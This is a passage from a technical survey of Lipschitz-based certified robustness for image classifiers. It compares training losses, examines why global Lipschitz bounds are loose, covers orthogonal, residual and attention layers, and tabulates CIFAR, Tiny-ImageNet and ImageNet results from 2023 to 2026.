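| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
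| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 5.01 |

Plain cross-entropy falls towards zero as the scale grows, although the classifier becomes no more robust. The LMT loss also falls towards zero at ε = 0.3, where the image is certified. At ε = 1 the image is not certified, and a large scale makes the loss much larger. Across a whole training set, increasing the scale lowers the loss on some images and raises it on others. A network whose Lipschitz constant is free to change can reach the scale that balances these effects.

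A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its logits in this way. To certify an image at 36/255 with the √2 certificate, it needs a margin of only √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. With ten classes, if the true logit exceeds each of the others by exactly this margin, softmax gives the true class a probability of 12%, compared with 10% for a random guess. The cross-entropy loss is therefore still high for an image at the edge of certification, and its gradient is nearly as large as for an image the network gets wrong.

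Dividing the logits by a temperature t before the softmax solves this. With t = 0.05, the margin of 0.2 becomes 4 and the true class gets a probability of 86%. Dividing by t has the same effect on the softmax as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/t, but someone has to choose t by hand.

The hinge loss, by contrast, causes trouble when the Lipschitz constant is free. Multiplying the logits by c multiplies the loss by c, because the margin and the required margin both grow by c. Shrinking all the logits therefore brings the loss toward zero without certifying any more images, and a constant network with L = 0 has zero loss. If L is fixed at 1 by construction, the required margin stays at √2 ε, and shrinking the logits only increases the shortfall.

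### Offset and temperature

On a 1-Lipschitz network, LMT's shift √2 ε L becomes a fixed number. Subtracting this number from the true logit has the same effect on the softmax as adding it to all the others. Brau and colleagues credit Prach and Lampert with extending LMT's loss to include a temperature. With offset m, the loss is

loss = t · log(1 + Σ over i ≠ t* of exp((fᵢ − fₜ* + m) / t)),

where t* now marks the true class and t is the temperature. A typical offset is √2 ε L. The factor t in front cancels the division by t when we differentiate, so a change of temperature doesn't by itself make the gradient larger or smaller.

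The temperature decides how the loss divides its effort between images and between classes. As t approaches zero, the largest exponent dominates the sum and the loss approaches max(0, m − M), which is the hinge loss. At a high temperature, the exponentials are all close to 1, and every wrong class gets almost the same push. The worked example with m = 1 gives:

| Temperature | Loss | First logit (true) | Second logit | Third logit |
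|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (hinge) | 0.50 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | −0.88 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 1 (LMT) | 1.10 | −0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.28 | −0.66 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

An easier image, with logits 5, 0 and 0, is certified at five times the required radius. The derivative of the loss with respect to its true logit is nearly zero at t = 0.25, −0.04 at t = 1 and −0.42 at t = 4. At the high temperature, training therefore keeps widening the margin even though the image is already certified.

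This fits the trade-off that Brau and colleagues describe, in which a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Because the distance between two images of different classes limits the sum of their margins, widening the margins of easy images can narrow those of difficult images near the boundary.

### Certificate regularization

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, took a different approach and rewarded the certified radius directly. They argued that once cross-entropy is small, its gradient no longer enlarges the margin, even if the network could learn a wider one. Their certificate regularization subtracts a multiple of the radius from the loss of a 1-Lipschitz network:

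loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The maximum matters because M is negative on misclassified images. Singla and colleagues found that without the maximum, the extra term penalized these images too heavily and the certificates on correctly classified images stayed small.

On correctly classified images, the new term pushes the true logit up and the strongest rival logit down, each at a constant rate of γ/√2, however large the margin M is. The formula would be useless if the Lipschitz constant L were unconstrained, because a network could drive the loss towards minus infinity by enlarging its logits. Dividing M by √2 L instead of √2 would prevent this.

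The experiments used LipConvnets, a family of 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks, with depths from 5 to 40 layers. The paper's most prominent result, from a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, is a gain of 5.81 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, with a loss of 0.29 points in clean accuracy. These changes combine the effects of a new activation function and certificate regularization. The activation alone added 1.44 points of certified accuracy and 0.73 points of clean accuracy. Certificate regularization then added 4.37 points of certified accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by 1.02 points.

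The same subtraction at all eight depths gives the following changes, in percentage points.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.19 to −0.63 | −0.89 to +0.67 |
| Certified at 36/255 | +0.25 to +1.05 | −0.22 to +0.84 |
| Certified at 72/255 | +2.22 to +3.21 | +0.39 to +1.79 |
| Certified at 108/255 | +4.25 to +5.09 | +0.69 to +1.67 |

The benefit grows with the radius, as expected, because the term keeps widening margins after an image is certified at 36/255. The benefit is much smaller on CIFAR-100. Singla and colleagues give γ as 0.5 in their general settings but 0.1 for these results, so it makes sense to try both when repeating the experiment.

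### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that certificate regularization tries to widen every margin at once, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do. They list three problems with the regularization term: its gradient jumps when an image goes from misclassified to correct, images with wide margins come to dominate the gradient, and the network tends to lose clean accuracy in exchange for wider margins.

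The jump does occur, and Singla and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 show the loss of clean accuracy. Lai and colleagues plot the gradient with respect to the true class's probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. But training changes the logits, and the extra term's gradient with respect to them is constant. The term therefore dominates on easy images only in the sense that the gradient of cross-entropy fades there.

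Their own loss, logit annealing, combines an offset and a temperature with a factor that reduces the push on images whose margins are already wide:

loss = −T (1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the true class's probability after subtracting an offset ξ from its logit and dividing all logits by the temperature T. The default values are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With β = 0, the factor disappears, leaving the offset cross-entropy of the previous section. The factor is inspired by the focal loss, which also gives less weight to examples that a classifier already handles well. Despite its name, the annealing depends on each image's current margin rather than on a schedule.

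The derivative with respect to the true logit shows how quickly the push fades. It is −(1 − p)^β (1 − p − βp log p), compared with −(1 − p) when β = 0. The table gives the size of this upward push for a two-class problem, using γ = 0.5 for certificate regularization and the default values for the last two columns.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularization | Offset and temperature only | Logit annealing |
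|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

How each column changes from top to bottom matters more than its overall size, since the learning rate can compensate for size. Certificate regularization levels off at about 0.35. Logit annealing has a strong effect up to a margin of about 1 and almost none at 2. With the √2 certificate, a margin of 2 means a radius of 1.41, more than three times the largest radius in the tests, 108/255. The loss therefore keeps increasing an image's margin well past the point of certification before its effect shifts to other images.

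Lai and colleagues support the design with a theorem that a network of limited complexity must have a high average margin loss. The lower bound on the loss is the classification error minus twice a measure of complexity, minus a term for the sample size. They bound the complexity by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an input vector, divided by the margin τ at which the penalty ends. A CIFAR image with all values at 0.5 has length 27.7, so with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and τ = 2, the complexity could be as high as 13.9. The lower bound is then negative, and since the loss is never negative anyway, the theorem does not limit how wide margins can be at realistic sizes.

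The experimental observation is more convincing. No training image had a margin above 2.0, even when Lai and colleagues increased γ in certificate regularization.

The comparison of logit annealing with cross-entropy used a 10-layer LipConvnet. The cells give, in percent, clean accuracy and certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|
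| CIFAR-10 | 77.5 / 62.1 / 44.8 / 29.2 | 76.9 / 63.4 / 47.2 / 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5 / 34.1 / 22.6 / 14.4 | 48.6 / 35.4 / 24.5 / 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.0 / 26.3 / 17.0 / 10.3 | 39.4 / 28.1 / 18.2 / 11.6 |

Certified accuracy rose at every radius, and clean accuracy fell only on CIFAR-10. But this comparison introduces the offset, the temperature and the annealing factor together, so the gain could come from any of them.

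Lai and colleagues report that logit annealing also did better than certificate regularization on LipConvnets with three kinds of layer, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing increased it only to 0.080. Much of the extra radius from certificate regularization apparently went to images that already had a large one, which may explain why it did worse.

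On CIFAR-10, logit annealing has no clear advantage over certificate regularization. At 108/255, logit annealing gained 3.4 points over cross-entropy on the 10-layer network, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Certificate regularization gained 4.3 points at the same depth with the same drop in clean accuracy, although the layers and activations differed.

The results on larger networks are also mixed. BRONet, the main architecture in the paper, has mostly 1-Lipschitz layers, but the Lipschitz constant of its first layer is free. Lai and colleagues therefore combine logit annealing with EMMA, whose shifts penalize a large constant in that layer. On CIFAR-10, adding logit annealing to the medium-sized BRONet raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. On CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at 108/255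 by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

The most informative test changed only the loss of a LiResNet on ImageNet, to logit annealing. Clean accuracy rose from 47.3% to 47.8%, and certified accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. Logit annealing therefore seems most useful on large datasets with many classes, where a network of limited capacity has more difficult images to allocate its margins to.

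### The losses side by side

The table assumes that the network classifies the image correctly. "Nearest rival" means the wrong class with the highest logit. For GloRo, the limiting rival is the wrong class that sets the bottom class's score.

| Loss | Wrong classes it pushes down | Size of the shift or extra push | Gradient to the Lipschitz bound | Images already certified at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
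| LMT | All | √2 ε L, or ε times each pairwise constant; α reduces it on uncertified images | Yes | Full shift; the push fades but never stops |
| GloRo cross-entropy | All, but mainly the limiting rival | ε times the limiting rival's pairwise constant, in the bottom class | Yes, through the limiting rival | The push fades but never stops |
| EMMA | All | Each pairwise constant times the current radius, clipped to between 0 and ε | Yes | Same as pairwise LMT without α |
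| Hinge | Nearest rival only | Required margin of √2 ε L | None in a 1-Lipschitz network; with a free constant, the loss can collapse to zero | No push |
| Offset cross-entropy with temperature | All, more evenly at high temperature | Fixed offset m, typically √2 ε L | None in a 1-Lipschitz network | The push fades, more slowly at high temperature |
| Certificate regularization | All through cross-entropy, with an extra push on the nearest rival | No shift; constant extra push of γ/√2 | None in a 1-Lipschitz network | The extra push never fades |
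| Logit annealing | All | Fixed offset ξ, with a factor (1 − p)^β on the loss | None, unless combined with EMMA for layers with a free constant | The push continues until the margin approaches ξ, then almost stops |

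## How loose the global bound is, and what tightens it

The certified radius is a margin divided by a computed Lipschitz bound, so a bound ten times larger than necessary makes the radius ten times too small. The computed bound may be loose because it exceeds the network's true global constant, and that constant may also exceed the local constant around a particular image.

### Two separate gaps

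As in the earlier batch-normalization example, one layer can undo the stretching of another. The layers diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) each have norm 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but their composition is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is just as loose with a ReLU between them, because halving ReLU(2a) gives ReLU(a), so the pair computes a plain ReLU, which also has constant 1. Ten such pairs in a row give a bound of over a million for a function whose constant is still 1. The product of two norms is exact only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most.

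A one-dimensional example shows the gap between global and local Lipschitz constants. Suppose there are two classes and f(x) is the difference between their logits. The pairwise radius is then |f(x)| divided by the Lipschitz constant of f. Suppose also that f(0) = 0 and that f has slope 1 up to x = 5 and slope 10 beyond it. The input x = 1 is at distance 1 from the decision boundary. The global constant is 10, which gives a certified radius of only 0.1. Within distance 1 of the input the slope never exceeds 1, so the local constant gives a certified radius of 1, the full distance to the boundary.

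A better calculation can close the gap between the product and the global constant without changing the network. Closing the gap between the global and local constants requires either a separate bound for each image or a network with more even slopes, because the current network is as steep as the global constant somewhere.

### What the product rules out

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that the weak point is the product bound, not the Lipschitz constant itself. They first showed that good Lipschitz classifiers exist. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, the score can be built from cones of height 1 and radius c/2, one over each image, pointing up for one class and down for the other, with a score of 0 everywhere else. The slope is 2/c, so the certified radius at every image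 is c/2.

Huster and colleagues measured c in l2 as 4.06 for MNIST and 4.58 for CIFAR-10, after dropping the 5% of images closest to another class. The cones would then certify radii of 2.03 and 2.29, the latter 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255. They acknowledge that the cones memorize the images and would probably do badly on new ones. But they found that the networks' certificates were similar on training and test images, and that larger networks and longer training barely improved the training certificates. They took this as a sign that the networks could not express the functions needed.

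Their counterexample is |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. The second adds the two results and also has norm √2, so the product is 2.

No choice of weights lets a network with one hidden layer compute |x| with a product of layer norms below 2. Huster and colleagues prove this by adding up all the changes in a function's slope from left to right, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a contributes a slope that jumps once, between 0 and aw, so it adds at most 2|aw| to this total. The sum of |aw| over all units must therefore be at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the product of the two layers' norms, so the product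 is also at least 2.

A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and n turns has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its total is 2n + 2, so its product is at least n + 1. Approximating a sine wave arbitrarily well along the whole line would need an unbounded product.

Huster and colleagues prove the limit for ReLU networks of any depth, but only in the l∞ norm. They extend it to l2 in one line, claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its l∞ norm. This is false for the first layer of their own example, where the spectral norm is √2 and the l∞ norm is 1. (The inequality would also have to run the other way for the argument to work.)

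For |x|, a weaker limit in l2 holds at any depth. When x is large and positive, only the first-layer units with positive weights respond to it, and when x is large and negative, only those with negative weights do. Each group alone must therefore produce a slope of magnitude 1 at the output. If the norms of the remaining layers multiply to P, each group's weights must have length at least 1/P, so all the first-layer weights together have length at least √2/P. The full product is then at least √2, however many ReLU layers are added, so it cannot reach 1.

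One way around the problem is to bound two layers together. Huster and colleagues discuss an earlier method that considers every pattern of active and inactive hidden units and uses the steepest slope as the bound. For |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 with one unit active and 0 with both, so the bound is exactly 1. The number of patterns doubles with every hidden unit, so in practice the method solves a relaxed version of the problem. It also counts patterns that no input can produce, and its bounds can be arbitrarily loose for oscillating functions.

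### A suitable function always exists

Leino and colleagues proved that a global Lipschitz constant can certify as much as local constants can on any finite set of images. If a classifier f certifies every image in a finite set S at radius ε using local constants, then there is another function g that makes the same predictions on S and certifies all of S at ε using one global constant.

The construction has four steps:

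1. Divide the input space into cells, one for each image in S, so that each cell contains the points closer to its image than to any other. This is a Voronoi tessellation.
2. Keep only the walls between cells whose images have different predictions. These walls form the decision boundary of g.
3. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these walls.
4. Set g(x) to d(x)/ε on one side of the boundary and −d(x)/ε on the other.

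The global Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. If two points are on the same side of the boundary, their distances to it differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them.

We still need to show that each image is more than ε from the boundary. Two images in S with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, by the same midpoint argument as for global robustness. A point on the wall between them is equally far from each, so it is more than ε from each, and no other image in S is closer to it. Thus d exceeds ε at every image, and |g| exceeds 1, the score required for certification at ε.

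For example, let S contain 0 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other, with ε = 0.9. The only wall between the two classes is at 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The three points are at distances 2, 1 and 1 from it. Dividing by 0.9 gives scores of size 2.22, 1.11 and 1.11, all above 1.

The theorem doesn't answer Huster and colleagues' objection, as Leino and colleagues point out. It shows that g exists, but it doesn't show that training can find g or that any network computing g has a layerwise product near 1/ε. It also doesn't cover new images. The function g has the same boundary as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest image in S. Still, if a GloRo Net certifies few images, the proof rules out the explanation that global constants are inherently too weak for the data.

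### Measured gaps

The measurements estimate a network's true Lipschitz constants by searching for places where its output changes steeply. Any slope found is a lower bound on the constant, so the true gap between the computed bound and the constant is at most the measured gap.

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the certified radius and the size of the adversarial perturbations they found into three ratios for their small MNIST network. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from the largest gradients they could find and searched for small adversarial perturbations with the DeepFool attack.

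| Ratio | Ordinary training | LMT |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound to global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Smallest perturbation found to the radius from the local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For ordinary training, the ratios multiply to 82, close to the factor of 81 between the median attack and the median certificate given earlier. That gap would have to shrink about eightfold for the certificate to come within a factor of ten of the attack. The product of per-layer bounds is the main source of the looseness, and training against it removes most of the excess.

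Leino and colleagues instead used an optimizer to search for pairs of inputs that maximize the slope of a logit difference. The inputs could move anywhere, and the optimizer ran for 7,500 steps from each of 100 starts. For the local constant, they kept both inputs within ε of a test image and averaged the results over 100 images. The MNIST rows below are for ε = 1.58.

| Network | Computed bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope near an image |
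|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo with MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo with MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo with MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On the GloRo Nets, the steepest slope found by search is 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the decline may come from the search, which gets harder as images get larger. Leino and colleagues also suggest that they used fewer power iterations when training on the larger datasets, but they list five for every MinMax network.

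For ordinary networks on MNIST, Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates of the global and local Lipschitz constants differ by only 13%, while Leino and colleagues' estimates differ by a factor of eight. The two groups used different networks and search methods, so neither figure should count as typical.

Using the steepest slope found on CIFAR-10 in place of the computed bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The extra certificates would not be proofs, because the true constant may be larger than that slope. For the same reason, 64% is about the most that computing the global constant exactly could achieve on this network. The network's accuracy under the PGD attack was 69.2%, so about half the gap between certified and attacked accuracy must come from something other than the product of layer bounds, such as uneven slopes or perturbations that the attack missed.

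### Bounds for one image at a time

A local bound can ignore units that output zero everywhere near the image. For example, if a first layer diag(3, 1) followed by ReLU receives the input (−1, 2), the first unit's pre-activation is −3 and stays negative under any perturbation smaller than 1. The unit therefore outputs zero throughout the ball of radius 1 around the input. Removing it lowers the Lipschitz constant of this part of the network from 3 to 1, which triples the certified radius, up to a maximum of 1 because the local constant holds only inside the ball.

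Finding the inactive units in deeper layers requires a range for every unit's input over the whole ball. These ranges differ for each image, so memory grows with the batch. BCP computes them during training as well as certification. On Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues measured 799 seconds per epoch for BCP and 40 for a GloRo Net, and the GloRo Net certified more images.

A later local method, by Huang and co-workers (2021), improved only slightly on GloRo Nets. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, it certified 60.7% on CIFAR-10, against 60.0% for a GloRo Net with the same layout, and 23.4% against 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was also a little higher on both datasets. Hu and colleagues judged the method too demanding in time and memory to train on ImageNet.

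These gains look small next to the ratios in the last table because certified accuracy counts only whether a radius exceeds ε. The slope near a typical Tiny-ImageNet picture is only 6% of the computed bound, so an exact local constant might enlarge some radii 16 times. But that network had 22.4% certified accuracy and 32.3% accuracy under PGD attack, so even perfect local bounds could add at most ten points without retraining.

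The global bound can handle most images with no extra computation, leaving a slower local method to run only on those that the network rejects. Leino and colleagues suggest such a fallback for cases where the global bound is insufficient. It is sound because one valid proof, from either method, is enough to certify an image.

### Sorting instead of cutting off

With MinMax, the global bound for the absolute value is exact. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MinMax sorts the pair into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (−1/√2, 1/√2) turns this into |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product is 1 instead of the 2 that ReLU gives. The ReLU bound is looser because ReLU discards one of the two values at each x, so the unused weight adds to the norm without adding to the slope.

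Anil and co-workers proved that sorting networks can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant. The proof relies on the networks' ability to compute the maximum and minimum of two functions. Suppose a family of 1-Lipschitz functions contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and, for any two points, has a member that takes any pair of values the Lipschitz condition allows there. Then the family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. A network gets the maximum and minimum of two functions by computing them side by side and sorting the outputs.

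Brau and colleagues caution that the theorem holds for weights constrained in l∞ and doesn't transfer directly to l2. The difficulty is that, by the concatenation rule from earlier, two 1-Lipschitz functions side by side have a bound of √2 in l2. The product bound on their maximum is then also √2, although the maximum is 1-Lipschitz. In l∞ the side-by-side bound stays at 1. The theorem also covers only functions with a single output.

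ReLU networks don't consistently have looser measured bounds than MinMax networks. The steepest slope found in Leino and colleagues' ReLU GloRo Nets was 94% of the computed bound on MNIST (3.0 of 3.2) and 43% on Tiny-ImageNet (3.3 of 7.7), against 83% and 47% with MinMax. But the ReLU networks certified far fewer images. A likely explanation is that training keeps a ReLU network away from functions whose computed bound would be large. This would make the bound look tight on the trained network but reduce the network's accuracy.

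### Skip connections

For a residual block x + g(x), where K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the branch g, the addition rule gives a bound of 1 + K. Hu and colleagues explain why this is usually loose. The bound is exact only if the branch's output points the same way as its input at the point of greatest stretch, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. For a linear branch whose output is always at right angles to its input, the block's constant is √(1 + K²). With K = 1, the constant is 1.41 while the bound is 2, and over ten blocks these multiply to 32 and 1,024.

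Their remedy, the linear residual network (LiResNet), puts a single convolution in the branch and moves the activation outside the block. The block x + Conv(x) is then linear and equals one convolution, whose kernel is the original with 1 added at the centre of each channel's connection to itself. Power iteration on this merged kernel gives the norm of the whole block.

For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.2, −0.5, 0.2) has norm 0.9 on a long signal. The addition rule adds 1 for the skip connection, which gives a bound of 1.9 for the block. Merging the skip connection into the kernel gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), which also has norm 0.9. For twelve such blocks, the bound is about 2,200 under the addition rule and 0.28 with merged kernels.

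In the earlier comparison of losses, LiResNet certified about seven points more than a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 when both trained with EMMA. Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary residual network of the same depth, 12 blocks, which certified 60.0%, 6.3 points less than LiResNet. The tighter bound can explain LiResNet's lead over the ordinary residual network but not over the plain one, because a plain convolution's norm is as easy to compute as that of a LiResNet block. The lead over the plain network must come from training, since the skip connection lets gradients pass through many layers. The plain network trailed by only 1.5 points at six blocks and failed to train at 18.

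Another way to keep a skip connection is to choose a nonlinear branch that partly cancels the input. The convex potential layer, which Brau and colleagues list among the 1-Lipschitz constructions, computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

where θ is an unconstrained matrix of parameters and ‖θ‖ its spectral norm. The branch alone has a bound of 2, so the addition rule gives 3. But at any x the layer's matrix of slopes is the identity minus a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. The difference has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and since it is symmetric, its norm is at most 1.

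With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. This is Huster and colleagues' counterexample with the sign reversed. The layer builds it from a ReLU and has a bound of exactly 1. Their proof covers only networks without skip connections.

In 2025, Murari and co-workers generalized this observation. They proved, according to Brau and colleagues, that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded region. So the trouble comes from stacking ReLU layers without a direct path around them, rather than from ReLU itself. It is unknown whether the result extends to several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. Like the GloRo theorem, the result shows what such networks can represent, but not whether training will find those solutions.

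### Orthogonal layers

The example with diag(2, 0.5) works because each layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm equals the product of the individual norms, since both are 1.

To train such a layer, one can let gradient descent change an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix from it. The Cayley transform does this in two steps. First form A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed. Then compute

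Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are purely imaginary, so I + A can't have an eigenvalue of zero. Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors in QᵀQ commute and cancel to leave the identity, so Q is orthogonal.

For example, let θ have rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Different values of θ give other rotations, but none gives a layer that stretches its input.

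For convolutions, the method applies the transform to the small matrix at each spatial frequency, as in the Fourier calculation of spectral norms. According to Brau and colleagues, the resulting kernels would be as large as the image, so the network multiplies in frequency space, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer, even at prediction time. Hu and colleagues found that orthogonalizing kernels took more computation than GloRo's penalty on the bound and gave lower accuracy in their experiments.

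In principle, orthogonal layers with MinMax close both gaps. Away from ties, MinMax only swaps values, so if all hidden layers are square, the Jacobian from the input to the last features is orthogonal. The gradient of the difference between two logits then has norm ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ at every such point, where wⱼ and wᵢ are the last layer's weight rows, so the computed, global and local constants are equal. But real classifiers have to reduce thousands of pixel values to fewer features, and layers that do this can't preserve the length of every vector.

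### Corners in the boundary

Even when all the constants agree, the certificate can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. For example, MinMax computes the score max(x₁, x₂) of a two-value input with a Lipschitz bound of 1. The score is negative only where both values are negative, so the boundary is the edge of that quadrant, with a right-angled corner at the origin. At (3, 4) the score is 4, so the certified radius is 4, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, at distance 5. Along the straight line to the corner, the score falls by only 0.8 per unit of distance, which is less than the rate of 1 that the bound allows.

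A score equal to the distance would have rounded level curves around the corner. ReLU and MinMax networks are piecewise linear, so their level curves are made of straight segments and can only approximate an arc. Adding a third piece, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, to the maximum leaves the boundary and the Lipschitz constant unchanged but raises the score at (3, 4) to 4.95. More pieces bring the score closer to 5, but each one uses some of the network's capacity.

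This illustrates an argument from a 2023 paper by Leino on the limits of piecewise linearity. As Hu and colleagues summarize it, tight certification needs smooth level curves around the decision boundary, and learning these takes extra capacity. So even when its Lipschitz constant is computed exactly, a network may need to be larger to certify tightly than to represent the same boundary.

### Why self-attention has no global bound

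None of these methods helps with ordinary self-attention, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average over all of them. The weights come from a softmax of products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values they multiply.

Suppose each token is one number, all the layer's parameters are 1, and the three tokens are 0, s and −s. The first token's product with every token is 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first token rises by a tiny amount t, the weight on s rises, the weight on −s falls, and the output changes by about t(2s² + 1)/3. The slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows without limit as s grows, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs.

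Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, has a similar problem. It divides by the spread of the values in a token, and Brau and colleagues note that its gain grows without limit as that spread approaches zero.

Some attention layers do have a bound, such as one that replaces the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Hu and colleagues tested a Lipschitz form of attention on CIFAR-10 and certified 56.6% of the images. Replacing the attention with a layer whose mixing weights don't depend on the input raised this to 62.6%, and also making the other residual blocks linear raised it to 63.3%. On CIFAR-100, making the blocks linear mattered more, raising certified accuracy from 33.7% to 36.5%. All these variants remained below LiResNet. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates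 at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

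## Accuracy lost and certified accuracy gained

In 2021, a GloRo Net certified 58.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255 and classified 77.0% of them correctly. By 2026, the best Lipschitz-based network certified 81.7% and classified 92.7% correctly, close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. On datasets with more classes, certified networks still lose roughly 20 to 35 points of clean accuracy.

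### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Four networks account for most of the progress since 2023. The first was LiResNet, trained with the EMMA loss. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) then added eight wide dense layers with orthogonal weights to the end of LiResNet and improved its training data. BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025) builds its convolutions from matrices of the form I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which preserve a vector's length because they reverse the part that lies in the span of θ's columns and leave the rest unchanged. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) dropped convolutions and scaled up to two billion parameters.

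Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, in percent. If a cell has only two numbers, the second is certified accuracy at 36/255. "Generated" means that the training set also contained images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated | ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNeXt | no | – | 82 | 86 | 94 |
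| LiResNet with EMMA (2023) | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 81.3 / 66.9 |
| LiResNet with EMMA (2023) | yes | – | 46.7 / 33.6 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 82.1 / 70.1 |
| Recipe (2023) | no | – | 40.9 / 26.2 / 15.7 / 8.9 | 53.0 / 40.2 / 28.3 / 19.2 | 81.0 / 69.8 / 56.3 / 42.9 |
| Recipe (2023) | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | 48.4 / 37.0 / 26.8 / 18.6 | 62.1 / 50.1 / 38.5 / 29.0 | 87.0 / 78.1 / 66.6 / 53.5 |
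| BRONet (2025) | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | 41.2 / 29.0 / 19.0 / 12.1 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 29.1 / 20.3 | 81.6 / 70.6 / 57.2 / 42.5 |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | 61.6 / 49.1 / 37.7 / 27.2 | 87.2 / 78.3 / 67.4 / 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 45.5 / 35.0 / 25.9 / 18.0 | 57.4 / 44.1 / 31.9 / 22.2 | 85.0 / 73.2 / 58.8 / 43.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | yes | – | – | 63.6 / 55.2 / 39.2 / 28.3 | 92.7 / 81.7 / 68.6 / 55.8 |

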